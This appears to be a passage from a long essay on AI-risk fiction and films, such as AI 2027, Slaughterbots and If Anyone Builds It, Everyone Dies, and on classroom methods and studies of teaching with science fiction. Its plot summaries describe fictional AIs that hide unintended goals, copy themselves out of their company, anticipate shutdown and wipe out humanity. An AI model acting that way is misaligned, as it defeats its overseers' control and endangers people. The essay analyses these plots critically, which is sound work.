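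*We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, the video version of the scenario, is about half an hour of narration. Readers of the website can open notes on why the authors expect each development, and in one note the authors warn that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. The website also has a supplement with competing guesses about what goals an AI might have. A half-hour film cannot include all of this, and most of what it leaves out is the authors' reasoning and doubt.

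### The moving dates

The title *AI 2027* caused its own difficulties. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the year its authors thought most likely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), not the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. AGI here means AI that outperforms top human experts at practically every mental task. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that people read it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. He admitted that the team had kept the date partly because changing it would be annoying.

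A forecast's most likely year for AGI can be far from its median, the year by which the total chance of arrival reaches 50 per cent. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in each of 2029 and 2030, and smaller chances in every later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total reaches 55 per cent.

In January 2026, newspapers confused a most likely year with a median. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the AI 2027 forecasters now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project objected that such reports compared an old most likely year with a new median, and presented Lifland's later dates as Kokotajlo's.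 The real change was smaller, with Kokotajlo's median for AGI moving from 2028 to the end of 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The project was right about the statistics, but a year in a title is bound to look like a prediction, and the project conceded that it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

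The largest change came on 10 November 2026. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think an AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gathered reactions to the METR estimate, including a separate section for sceptics.

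These revisions concern how fast AI improves, so they support the first half of the story and count against dismissing it because of the January headlines. They are much weaker evidence for the second half, because an AI system could be built on schedule and still have the aims its makers wanted.

### *Writing Doom* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom* (2024) does not present a single version of events. The 27-minute film won the top prize in a competition run by the Future of Life Institute, which also funded *Slaughterbots*. It follows the writers of a television series who must make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season. A new colleague with a doctorate in machine learning keeps finding fault with their ideas. When they ask why the machine would be evil and why the heroes can't simply turn it off, the newcomer explains that it needs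 no malice to be dangerous and would expect them to try turning it off.

The film's argument rests on the claim that people cannot outplan something that plans much better than they do. Because the characters are inventing a plot, viewers can see which parts are made up, and the film makes fun of the Hollywood pattern while explaining what is wrong with it. It spends much less time on how a company would come to build such a system or how hard it would be to give the system the right aims. It also has no second expert who knows as much as the newcomer and disagrees.

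The fictional part of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) follows a single plot. A company called Galvanic sets its new model, Sable, to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable has picked up preferences during training that nobody intended, and it concludes that it could satisfy them better outside the company's control. It hides this, gets copies of itself out, raises money and recruits people. Later it releases an engineered disease, which leaves the survivors dependent on machines. Sable eventually makes itself far more intelligent, and humanity dies out.

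Yudkowsky and Soares place the decisive step at the start, when training produces preferences that nobody chose. Several of the book's early non-fiction chapters defend that claim. The story leaves little room for rival AI systems that might notice Sable, or for earlier, smaller failures that people could have learned from. In a related criticism, Clara Collier argued in her review for the magazine *Asterisk* that the book's case depends on a sudden leap in ability, and that Yudkowsky and Soares do not properly defend this assumption. They hold that speed is not essential, because however gradually AI improves, there will be a first system strong enough to defeat humanity, and nobody can practise on it beforehand. That is a reasonable answer, but the disagreement remains, since slow progress would let engineers practise on systems that are nearly strong enough.

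Sable leaves its company, while Agent-4 stays at its own. Lifland's argument about chips, if correct, counts against one of Sable's main moves. The two groups of writers agree about the danger but disagree about what a dangerous AI would do first, which is a good reason not to treat either plot as a forecast.

### The problem of detail

A specific story often feels more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group of people, most of them professional analysts, how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations during the following year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group gave higher estimates,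 which cannot be right, because relations break off in every case where both events happen. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

Suppose a reader divides a story like *AI 2027* into five steps:

1. AI automates research at about the predicted time.
2. China steals a leading model.
3. The model acquires aims that nobody chose.
4. People hand it control.
5. It kills them.

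If a reader gives each of a story's five steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the first two together is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. It falls to 51 per cent with the third step, 41 with the fourth and about 33 with the fifth. The whole story is therefore about twice as likely to fail as to come true, even though each step is likely. A sixth step with the same chance would lower the story's chance to 26 per cent.

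Lifland told Filan that the team had accepted this trade-off. A vague claim is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives critics something to dispute. He also pointed out that a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome can end up with an unlikely story. If there is a 3 per cent chance of some extraordinary event each month, that writer will never include one, but the chance of at least one in three years is about 67 per cent. Lifland thinks that *AI 2027* probably has too few surprises.

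Defenders of a scenario usually say that it illustrates a class of futures, and that readers should care about the chance of the whole class. In the example, the theft is not essential, and neither is the killing, because a permanent loss of control would count as an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived. If the date does not matter either, only the third and fourth steps remain, and the reader's estimate rises to 64 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same defence with a chess analogy, in which a beginner playing a champion can predict who will win but not the moves.

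The defence is sound, but it does not support the essential steps. A sceptic who gives each of those two steps a 30 per cent chance arrives at 9 per cent for the same class of futures, and vivid plotting should not change that estimate. Some apparent details are also essential. If AI takes ten years longer to automate research, engineers have ten more years to find and correct unintended aims, so the third step becomes less likely too. Lifland considers a slow transition plausible but says it feels less pressing, partly because people would still have time to act.

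Critics of *AI 2027* have mostly disputed its numbers. The blogger titotal criticized the model used to forecast its dates, and the *AI 2027* team admitted that a graph it had circulated did not show a typical run of that model. Lifland accepted some of these corrections but rejected the broader claim that such scenarios have little value. He was more disappointed that so few people had written good alternatives.

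Reading several scenarios together makes it easier to see each as one example of a wider class. CFG offers five, arranged by how fast AI progresses and how few organisations control it. In the slowest, models in 2026 still struggle with basic reasoning, and a shortage of data holds them back. The METR estimate is strong evidence against that scenario, but readers who have seen all five are still less likely to mistake any one of them for a prediction.

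### The chatbots' 70 per cent

Film-makers who want a number for the risk but do not have one can end up citing chatbots. The title of a 16-minute YouTube video from 2024, narrated by the actor Stephen Fry, refers to a "$100B plan" with a "70% risk of killing us all". On screen, the video attributes a 70 per cent chance of extinction to two chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The narration adds that the work of the AI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton was probably part of the AI's "risk calculations".

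Users of LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI risk write, disagreed about the video *The $100B plan with 70% risk of killing us all*. One called it by far the best introduction for lay people, succinct and accurate. Another found surprisingly few plain errors and mentioned just one, about OpenAI's supposed promise not to work with armed forces. A third would not recommend it to anybody who wanted to understand the subject, objecting to the frightening footage and above all to the chatbots' estimates. In one recorded exchange, the user had asked the chatbot to restate its answer in a more entertaining and blunt way. A newer model gave a lower figure of 40 to 50 per cent, but when asked to be completely honest, blunt and realistic, it put the chance of survival at only 30 to 40 per cent.

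The critic was right about the number. A chatbot writes an answer that suits its training and the question, and nothing in the video shows that either model had calculated a risk. An estimate that moves by 20 points when somebody asks for bluntness mainly reflects how the request was worded. Lifland's forecasts may also be wrong, but he publishes his reasons, and other people have found mistakes in them.

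Open Culture's *Stephen Fry Explains Why Artificial Intelligence Has a “70% Risk of Killing Us All”* (2024) repeats the video's 70% figure in its headline without mentioning that it came from chatbots. The article also quotes two scientists from the video who describe the danger differently. Stuart Russell says that people should worry about machines "not because they're conscious, but because they're competent". Max Tegmark calls them "creepy, super-capable, amoral psychopaths", which makes them sound like Hollywood villains, even though the film was meant to explain the risk.

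The critic accepted that public communication involves a trade-off between accuracy and appeal, and admitted that a more careful text of their own had not spread widely. But they thought LessWrong would rightly have criticised an equally misleading video that argued the opposite. If a company's publicist asked the same chatbots for a calm, reassuring answer and put "1% risk" on the screen, viewers would have no reason to believe that figure, just as the original video gave them no reason to believe the 70 per cent.

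## How teachers use films and stories in class

Each of the films and stories described so far leaves out something students need, so a lot depends on what the teacher adds. Some teachers assign a recording as homework and spend the lesson on argument. Others ask the class a fixed sequence of questions about a film, or ask students to invent a disaster themselves. Most published accounts come from the people who designed the lessons. Few of the lessons deal with autonomous weapons, and even fewer with losing control of AI, but most of the methods would carry over to both topics.

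### Harvard's module on autonomous weapons

In spring 2020, Harvard students taking a course on autonomous robots spent one class on whether it is morally acceptable to use lethal autonomous weapons in combat. Grant wrote the module for Embedded EthiCS, a programme that pairs philosophy graduate students with computer science teachers, according to the Harvard Gazette. The students had learned to program robots that move, see and navigate, and an arms maker could use the same skills, so one question for the class was whether engineers should pledge not to work on such weapons.

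Grant wanted students to state the main moral arguments on each side and to tell two types of argument apart. Consequentialist arguments are about the weapons' results, such as how many people die. A non-consequentialist argument might be that a machine should never decide to kill a person, even if fewer people died. Students also had to distinguish different meanings of "autonomous" and understand that a legal weapon may still be immoral. The class began with autonomy in robots and then turned to the Martens Clause, a passage in the treaties on the law of war that appeals to humanity and public conscience where no specific rule applies. It then covered the arguments about outcomes, for and against, followed by the argument from human dignity and finally the responsibilities of engineers.

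The group exercise came early, after a short introduction to existing weapons. Small groups listed the risks and benefits of using autonomous weapons in combat, and one student from each group reported back. Students considered what would probably happen, given current technology, and left the question of right and wrong for later. Grant thought this order helped students with technical knowledge join in at once and gave the class material for the moral discussion.

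One group might predict fewer civilian deaths because a machine never panics, while another predicts more because the machine's camera cannot recognise a surrender. The two groups may agree about the value of civilian lives and disagree only about what the camera can do. If they had started with "Is it wrong?", they could have argued for an hour without noticing this.

To prepare, students watched a video that Grant described as a discussion in which Stuart Russell argues that the technology is already available and Paul Scharre answers that Russell's scenarios are unrealistic. Marty J. Wolf and Patrick Anderson, who led an outside evaluation of Grant's module in December 2021, instead found a 37-minute lecture followed by questions, 70 minutes in all. They found no debate, although the video's description named both men. The lecturer spent the first half hour on the history of autonomous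 weapons.

The two accounts cannot both be right about the same recording. The link may have led to a different video by 2021, or Grant may have described the event rather than what the recording shows, but neither document explains the discrepancy. Wolf and Anderson suggested that teachers could reconstruct the debate from the articles written by Scharre and by Russell's side after *Slaughterbots* came out.

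They also had practical concerns. A teacher needs to know some moral theory and the law of war, and the module supplies neither. The discussion is hard to grade and may lead to conflict among students. Grant reported that the students were enthusiastic from the start, but the module does not test what they learned.

### The case for using fiction

Many ethics courses for engineers and programmers rely on case studies, which are short accounts of real or invented dilemmas. Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Report*, argue that a good story can work better than a case study. Three of them, Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei, had proposed using stories earlier, in *Teaching AI Ethics Using Science Fiction*, and later helped write a textbook that contains twelve stories.

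One argument for teaching with stories is that students have to notice the problem themselves. A case study gives them a problem that somebody else has already picked out, but in a story, as in life, the problem turns up while a character is busy with something else. Characters also have their own interests and weaknesses, which helps readers see how a decision might hurt somebody unlike themselves. A story can also move a dispute to an unfamiliar place, so students with firm opinions about war may discuss an invented war more calmly.

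Only some stories have these advantages. *Slaughterbots* makes its problem even more obvious than most case studies do, so students get little practice in noticing problems for themselves. It also sets the attack on an ordinary university campus, which gives them little distance from the events. A short story with several things going on would suit the argument better.

Fiction does not feel distant to every student. The class at the University of Michigan-Flint skipped some graphic scenes, and its instructor recommends listing such content before students read a story at home. Age also matters, and Crowder told Russell he would not show *Slaughterbots* to his 10-year-old son.

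Burton and colleagues describe courses at six universities, and several of the discussion methods would work with a film. At Flint, students must restate a partner's position and check that they have understood it before criticising it. At Carleton University in Canada, groups take roles connected with the story and argue from those positions. At Simmons University in Boston, each team applies one ethical theory all semester, and its members then join mixed groups where every theory has a representative.

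### Students as writers

In the "Black Mirror Writers Room" exercise, students invent their own stories about technology causing harm. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder based the exercise on the television series *Black Mirror* and published slides for running it. *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination* (Klassen and Fiesler, 2022) describes the steps. Small groups choose a technology or an issue, such as biased algorithms. They work out where the technology might go next, what harm it could do and whose story would make the best warning. Then they write a short pitch for an episode on a slide that looks like a Netflix page. While sharing their pitches, they also discuss a "Light Mirror", or how people could prevent the future they invented.

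Writing a film makes students find a reason for the machine to turn bad, which they can take for granted when they watch one. One group at the University of Michigan invented a home assistant that imposes stricter and stricter rules until the owner is a prisoner in the house. Nobody in the story gave the assistant a wicked aim, so the students had arrived at something close to researchers' worry about AI.

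Klassen and Fiesler interviewed twelve university instructors, ten who had used the exercise and two who had invented similar ones. The instructors were mostly enthusiastic, but they were recruited because they had publicly shared that they used the exercise or had answered a call on social media. The sample therefore probably missed instructors who tried it once and gave up.

Even these instructors found problems. Some had no training in ethics and wanted a primer. Students who had never seen *Black Mirror* needed more introduction. Neil Ernst of the University of Victoria worried about asking students to imagine secret police using facial recognition when some of them might come from countries where that already happens.

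Morgan Ames, at Berkeley, pointed out that people who speculate rely heavily on their own experience and tend to imagine a white, middle-class user. None of the stories that instructors described to Klassen and Fiesler involved race. Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026) later used the same exercise in workshops that drew on Afrofuturist design and found pitches about survival, resistance and re-imagined technology, so the dangers that come up evidently depend partly on who takes part.

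One weakness of the exercise that matters for AI risk is that students can invent a harm the technology could not cause, and the class will still like the pitch if it is funny or frightening. A teacher could ask each group to mark which steps in its plot are already possible and which depend on something not yet invented.

Other teachers have students write programs. In one-hour sessions described in *Critiquing Computing Artifacts through Programming Satirical Python Scripts* (Padiyath, Nelson-Fromm and Ericson, 2023), 51 school and college students learned some programming and used it to mock software that had failed them. The example they saw accepts five common English names and rejects any other as not a name. At the US Military Academy, cadets in a philosophy course learned to program robot weapons with ethical rules and then fought battles on a simulated battlefield, according to West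 Point AOG's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019). Unlike a film, this exercise lets cadets see what happens when they write a bad rule.

At TU Delft in the Netherlands, groups of three or four plan a story in about 90 minutes without writing it out. *Reflecting on values in technological innovation through science fiction narrative mapping* (Marin, 2025) describes the exercise. Each group draws a card with an opening event and maps what follows on a large sheet of paper. Later it draws a card naming an emotion and another naming a value, and works both into the plot. The group then writes a desirable, an undesirable and a plausible ending, judging desirability by what happens to the value on its card.

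The first trial, with 19 master's students, went badly. Most groups took "desirable" to mean that the characters end up happy and "undesirable" to mean that they all die. One group understood human well-being as a trip to a spa, and the value appeared at only one point in the plot. When Marin surveyed the students three weeks after the course, only one mentioned the exercise, and that student thought it had too many steps and left too little time to reflect.

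Marin blamed the cards drawn halfway through for interrupting the students and planned to hand out all three at the start. But a second workshop, with university teachers, followed the same steps and produced coherent stories whose endings did depend on the values, so interruption cannot be the whole explanation. Marin suggests that the teachers were more experienced. Their opening cards also concerned their own work. One was about what technical universities should teach in 2050, when AI does most mental work. Because the comparison is based on Marin's own observations of two small groups, it cannot show which difference mattered.

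In lessons on AI existential risk, a teacher could prevent the "they all die" endings by requiring an undesirable ending in which everybody survives. Students would then have to think about a permanent loss of control, which hardly any film shows.

### Lessons built around one film

In *A Framework for the Classroom Use of Science-Fiction*, a paper for the American Society for Engineering Education, Elyas Masrour (2023) gives teachers four types of question to ask, in order, about any piece of science fiction: Recall, Reflect, Challenge and Decide. Students first recall details of the story, then connect it with something they have come across in real life. Next they question the obvious conclusion, if necessary by inventing a case where it fails. Finally, they state and defend an opinion.

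Masrour tested the method in an engineering ethics course at the University of Maryland with *Skywatch*, a ten-minute film in which two young people hack delivery drones and the company uses its drones to hunt them. One set of questions dealt with robots and force:

- **Recall:** Where does the film show force, and what were the operators trying to protect?
- **Reflect:** How would a violent event in the recent news have differed if a robot had used the force?
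- **Challenge:** Could giving machines more capacity for lethal force ever benefit society?
- **Decide:** What are your hopes and concerns about the future of such force?

The class lasted 75 minutes. Groups of six or seven spent ten minutes on each of four topics, and Masrour kept fifteen minutes for a closing discussion and a feedback form. Of the 69 students who replied, 68 said their group had an engaging conversation and 66 thought the format was effective.

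Masrour concluded that the discussions "undoubtedly" deepened students' understanding of technology and society, but the form does not support this. It recorded only students' impressions before they left the room, with no test of their knowledge or comparison with a class that had a different lesson. The figures are good evidence that the students enjoyed talking about the film. Masrour did call the trial very preliminary and wanted more before recommending the method.

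*Teaching AI Ethics Through Film* (Davis, 2026) describes a six-day unit on the animated film *Ron's Gone Wrong* for sixth-graders, who are usually eleven or twelve. In the film, children depend on companion robots called B*Bots, which collect large amounts of their personal information.

On the first two days, each student watches the film from the point of view of one character (an outsider, a bully, an influencer or a traditionalist family) and takes notes. Students with the same character then gather evidence about privilege, inclusion and the protection of personal data. On the fourth day they debate in character in mixed groups. On the fifth they write an AI policy for a fictional middle school, and on the sixth they present it and get anonymous comments from classmates. They also submit their policies to people outside the class, including an AI task force.

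Davis thinks that a child who would hesitate to say that AI favours wealthy people can say it when playing a character. Role-play also helps with controversial films because students can argue for a view without adopting it. A teacher using role-play with *Slaughterbots* would have to add a military commander, since the film has none. Davis does not report measuring what the children learned.

### A worked lesson on *Slaughterbots*

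A teacher could combine these methods in two lessons of about 50 minutes, using *Slaughterbots*, Scharre's critical essay and the reply from Russell and his co-authors. The aim is for students to distinguish between the film's claims, what is known and value judgements.

Before the film, the teacher explains who made it and why. Each student privately writes a definition of an autonomous weapon and rates their support for a ban from 1 to 7. After watching, students each write down several claims from the film (four is a good number to start with), and the class sorts them.

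| Claim in the film | What sort of claim it is | Question for the class |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city | An assertion by an invented salesman | What would each drone have to cost? |
| The film combines technologies that already exist | A factual claim by a real professor | Which parts exist, and has anybody put them together? |
| The drones "cannot be stopped" | An assertion in the story, which also implies a prediction | What would protect this campus, and at what price? |
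| Letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom | A prediction mixed with a value judgement | Which part could turn out to be false? |

Students can use arithmetic to test the salesman's claim that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. If half a city means 500,000 people and every drone finds a different victim, each drone can cost up to $50. If half the drones fail, the limit drops to $25. Students can then look up the price of a small drone with a camera and decide whether the claim is plausible now, could become plausible, or was only sales talk.

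Students can practise deciding what is known by reading one sentence from a United Nations report on fighting in Libya in 2020, quoted in *Killer Robots*, an aiEDU article for teachers. The sentence describes weapons that "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Many readers took this to mean that drones had attacked people on their own. As aiEDU points out, the sentence describes what the weapons could do but does not confirm that they did it. According to a later note in the article, *The New York Times* verified Ukraine's use of fully autonomous armed drones in July 2024. A student who correctly sorted "armies have used such drones" under "not known" in 2021 would now have to move it to "known".

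In the second lesson, half of each group reads Scharre's essay and the other half reads the reply. They mark whether each disagreement is about present facts, the future or values. Most are about the future. For each prediction, students write what evidence would count for or against it. The essays date from December 2017 and January 2018, so the teacher should bring newer reports to check them against.

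Pairs then use the Flint method, in which each student restates the opposing view until their partner agrees it is accurate. Finally, students rate the ban again, name one fact that would change their rating, and sort a new claim, such as "A treaty would keep these drones away from terrorists." Unlike the second rating, the sorting shows whether students have learned the skill.

### Does showing a campaign film amount to advocacy?

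A parent could reasonably object that this lesson still gives a campaign eight minutes of class time. *Slaughterbots* was made to win support for a treaty, the students cannot leave, and they may assume that the teacher endorses the film. Three readings from a campaign would raise the same objection, but a film is harder for students to question while it is playing.

Teachers have often assigned sources that disagree. A syllabus from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) includes a Human Rights Watch report and a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons alongside an article by Jeremy Rabkin and John Yoo, who argue that killer robots can make war less awful. Rabkin was also the guest speaker at that session, so students heard only his side in person. Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) list arguments from both sides in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, including supporters'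 claim that killer robots could deter an enemy as well as fight one.

Pairing opposing sources works only if they have comparable force. A thriller has more force than the few pages of text that follow it, and in the worked lesson Russell's side also comes last. The teacher can correct this by adding Scharre's further article, which CNAS announced in February 2018. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the film, also has a long podcast interview with Scharre that students can listen to.

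Students given two opposing sources can also miss a third position. A student who must argue for or against "killer robots" may never consider a ban limited to weapons that target people. aiEDU's article helps by separating weapons that need a human command to attack, weapons that a human can override, and weapons that act with no human involved. A class can then discuss which of these to allow.

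The other common reply is disclosure. Students should hear who paid for *Slaughterbots*, whose idea it was and what its makers wanted. The sequel is easy to introduce honestly because *Future of Life Institute* (2021), a notice from CHAI, the research centre where Russell works, describes it as a fictional video stressing the threat of autonomous weapons ahead of a UN meeting. Students should also hear about Scharre's work on Pentagon policy.

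Disclosure may not do much by itself. In the experiments by Green and Brock described earlier, telling readers that a story was fiction hardly changed how far they accepted the beliefs it conveyed. Warning students that a film was made to persuade them might work better, but those experiments did not test it. Teachers therefore have good reason to follow the disclosure with the sorting exercise, where students use what they have heard about the film's makers.

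Neither reply helps if the teacher has already chosen the conclusion. *Black Mirror Pedagogy* describes activities that use dystopian stories to develop "technoskeptical imaginations". Learning to question technology is a reasonable aim, but students should be free to decide in favour of it. They should also be free to form their own position when a lesson leads to action. Davis's pupils do this by writing their own policy and sending it to an AI task force. A teacher who ends a lesson on *Immoral Code* by handing round the campaign's petition is asking students to support demands they had no part in writing.

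## What students say and learn

Students usually say they enjoy lessons built around films. Few of the researchers who brought science fiction into these classrooms tested what students knew, so it is harder to tell whether they learn anything true. The clearest evidence on knowledge comes from pupils who watched a film about a journey to the centre of the Earth and picked up its mistakes.

### Killer bees in an AI course

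In spring 2019, an introductory AI course at Aalto University in Finland offered students extra credit for watching "Hated in the Nation", the *Black Mirror* episode in which a hacker turns robotic bees into weapons. *Applying Science Fiction to Course Design* (Ma, 2019), a master's thesis, reports their responses. The course required no programming or mathematics and ended with a lecture on the ethics of AI. About 170 students completed it, and 44 of them volunteered for the study. Each volunteer received four extra points, in a course normally marked out of 120, and a chance to win cinema tickets.

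The volunteers watched the episode in their own time and rated twelve statements from 1 (extremely agree) to 6 (extremely disagree). Low scores are favourable, and the midpoint is 3.5.

| Statement | Average response |
|---|---|
| I enjoyed watching the episode for this course | 1.89 |
| It helped me understand the ethics of AI | 1.93 |
| It helped me think critically about the ethics of AI | 1.84 |
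| It helped me understand the technology of AI | 3.14 |

The gap between ethics and technology is more informative than the high marks, which students could have given by agreeing with everything to please the researcher or because they love *Black Mirror*. They rated the episode more than a point higher on ethics than on technology, and on average they only just agreed that it had helped them understand how AI works.

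The volunteers also wrote roughly half a page on what they had learned about AI from the episode and how it related to the course. Forty-one of the 44 discussed ethics. Many asked whether the developer, the government, the police or the hacker was to blame for the killings, and some called for regulation or better security. One wrote that technology had made it much easier to do harm on a large scale, which is close to Russell's argument about autonomous weapons.

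The answers don't show that the episode strongly enhanced critical thinking about ethics, although Ma concluded that it did. The last lecture also covered who is responsible for an AI's actions, and the essay question required students to connect the episode with the course, so they might have written much the same about a newspaper article.

Ma sorted the answers by topic without marking them right or wrong, though their quality varied. One student noticed that the bees' system worked as intended throughout and that the trouble came from someone who maliciously altered it. This reading is accurate and separates misuse of AI from loss of control over it. Another student concluded that "seemingly good weak AI" might conceal harmful traits. The plot hardly supports that, since people are behind both the spying and the killing.

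Most of the students who commented on the teaching method liked it. Ma counted 25 positive comments and 9 negative ones. Some students thought the episode exaggerated what AI can do, and several said it contained little about AI. One complained of having to watch for an hour and a half to learn so little. Another wrote that it "did not teach me anything new about AI" and suggested *Ex Machina* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* instead.

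Ma suggests that lecturers could show a few clips or give a summary. This would save time, but the choice of clips matters. The students wrote most about responsibility, which they could do because a developer, a government, a police force and a hacker all contribute to the disaster. A clip of the bees attacking would leave out most of their roles.

The study's biggest weakness is that only about a quarter of the class took part. If the other 126 or so students had been indifferent, averaging 3.5 for enjoyment, the class average would have been about 3.1 instead of 1.89. Ma acknowledges that the volunteers may have liked science fiction more than their classmates. The extra credit probably attracted some who did not, including a student who wrote that the study had persuaded them to give *Black Mirror* another chance.

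The volunteers also gave their email addresses and submitted their course essays with the questionnaire, so their answers were not anonymous. The figures are decent evidence that willing students enjoy the episode and find it useful for ethics. But Ma did not test students before the viewing or use a comparison group, so the figures are not evidence that anybody learned more than they would have from an ordinary reading.

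### The films students liked and the films they thought about

A popular film does not always make students think about technology. At the University of Calgary, 89 undergraduates in three disability studies courses watched six films, each 4 to 15 minutes long, about neurotechnology (devices that connect with or alter the brain). *Perception and reaction of undergraduate critical disability studies students* (Salvatore, Sami and colleagues, 2025) analysed their written answers to four questions about each film.

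Students were most likely to say they liked the two documentaries. In one, four people with severe paralysis use a brain-computer interface to perform music with a string quartet, and 65 students said they liked all or part of it. Only 11 said the same of *Perfectly Natural*, a drama in which a couple sign their baby up for a virtual parenting system. But when students gave their general thoughts, 44 discussed the consequences of the technology in *Perfectly Natural*, and none did so for the music documentary. A teacher who chose films by popularity would have left out the one that prompted the most thought. However, nobody asked the students to rate the films, so these figures only count remarks they happened to make.

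*Adam & Eve MkII*, a four-minute film, is the closest of the six to AI existential risk. It is set after humans have died out and shows human memories being loaded into a robot's artificial brain. Of the 84 students who gave general thoughts on it, 29 brought up religion and 19 said they did not understand it. When the researchers asked about its effect on viewers, 18 mentioned climate change and 17 said it foreshadowed human extinction. Very short films leave a lot unexplained, and viewers interpret them through their existing worries.

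Biofaction, the Vienna organisation where two of the researchers work, states in its summary *Exploring neurotechnology and disability through film* that the films "effectively engaged students". The students wrote at length, but the assignment was marked. One of its four questions also asked whether each film had an impact on viewers, which invites the answer "yes". The assignment did not test what the students knew about neurotechnology before or after watching the films.

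### What comes to mind later

Students may enjoy a film but not apply it when they meet the technology themselves. *Postphenomenological Study* (Lim, Nicolaides and colleagues, 2025, in *Science and Engineering Ethics*) describes an exercise where this could happen. Thirty engineering students assembled power tools in teams of three. In all but one team, a restaurant pager signalled them to work faster. They believed an AI was sending the signals, but the researchers were controlling the pager by hand.

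Before the task, 18 of the students watched clips from science fiction films, including *Her* and *Ex Machina*. Nine of them saw the clips in a discussion led by a researcher who presented herself as a fellow learner, and the other nine saw them in a conventional lecture. The remaining 12 saw no clips. In group interviews after the task, only two of the 18, one from the discussion and one from the lecture, used the films to describe what had happened to them.

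The student from the lecture group compared his stressful relationship with the pager to *Ex Machina* but didn't develop the comparison much. The other student, whom the researchers call Tai, noticed that a buzzer didn't fit her picture of AI. She said it would have been different if a woman had walked in, announced that she was a robot and told her to move quicker. Tai also thought that a human sending the signals would be biased, although a human was sending them.

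Lim and colleagues recommend open-ended discussion of science fiction, mainly on the basis of Tai. Two students out of 18 is a weak result, but the interview questions Lim and colleagues list were about the pager, not the films, so students who never mentioned the clips may still have been influenced by them. The experiment could not show whether the students had learned any facts about AI.

In *Using Science Fiction to Discuss Ethics in Software and Information Systems*, de Meireles and Silva asked students about fiction they already knew, rather than showing them a film. They gave a 12-question survey to a small group of software engineering students aged 19 to 21 at a Brazilian university, but don't report the group's exact size. Most students named no more than three works that deal with AI, robots or dilemmas about technology. The works ranged from the original *Star Trek* to *M3GAN*,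 but few students mentioned anything made before the mid-1980s.

Most of the students could recall a story in which a machine followed a rule too literally or made decisions that harmed people, but many could not say how the characters had tried to solve the problem. Some of the stories may have offered no solution. Still, a teacher who wants to discuss policy can't rely on students' memories of films they saw years ago.

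De Meireles and Silva conclude that science fiction shapes how young people think about ethics in computing. Their evidence is students' own accounts of its influence, such as "It influenced me to reflect on life". They discussed the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics with the class before handing out the survey, which included a question about those laws. Students who named the laws as an important lesson from fiction may have been remembering that discussion.

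### Stories written with ChatGPT

Students' own stories give researchers a written record of the students' thinking, unless a chatbot wrote them. In *Ethics of Justice and Ethics of Care*, Kiani, Kang and colleagues (2026) followed 19 students in a technology ethics course at the University of Nebraska at Omaha as they wrote three stories of about 1,000 words, each set in a possible future. Students wrote the first story, about facial recognition, without using AI. For the second, about humanoid robots, they could use ChatGPT freely. They wrote the third, about AI and jobs, after a lesson on how to use ChatGPT for creative writing.

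The researchers looked for twelve ethical principles in the stories. Six belonged to the ethics of justice, which emphasises fairness and universal rules, and six to the ethics of care, which emphasises relationships, emotion and vulnerability. In the results, guided use of AI increased the variety of care principles only, although the researchers' abstract reports an increase for both kinds. The variety of justice principles fell when students could use ChatGPT freely and recovered after the lesson, but ended no higher than without AI.

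The paper's discussion also describes care as peaking in the robot stories, which students wrote with free use of ChatGPT. But in the totals reported earlier, care makes up 41 per cent of the principles found in those stories, compared with 45 per cent in the first set and 48 per cent in the last. Each assignment also had a different topic, so nobody can separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of writing about robots or jobs. Kiani and colleagues accept that their design cannot show what caused the changes.

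Many of the robot stories had nearly identical plots. One student admitted, "The story was mostly written by ChatGPT," so an ethical principle in that story is weak evidence of the student's own reasoning. Students reported spending less time on the assignments once they could use AI, and were about as satisfied with the results as before. Most encouragingly, several students were surprised to find that they did not hate writing, and one kept working on a story until it passed 7,000 words.

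### Learning the film's mistakes

None of these five studies established whether students gained accurate knowledge. Ma and the Brazilian researchers relied mostly on students' opinions and reflections, Lim and colleagues on interviews, Salvatore and colleagues on a reflective assignment, and Kiani and colleagues on the content of stories. No AI study looked at knowledge directly, but one in geology did.

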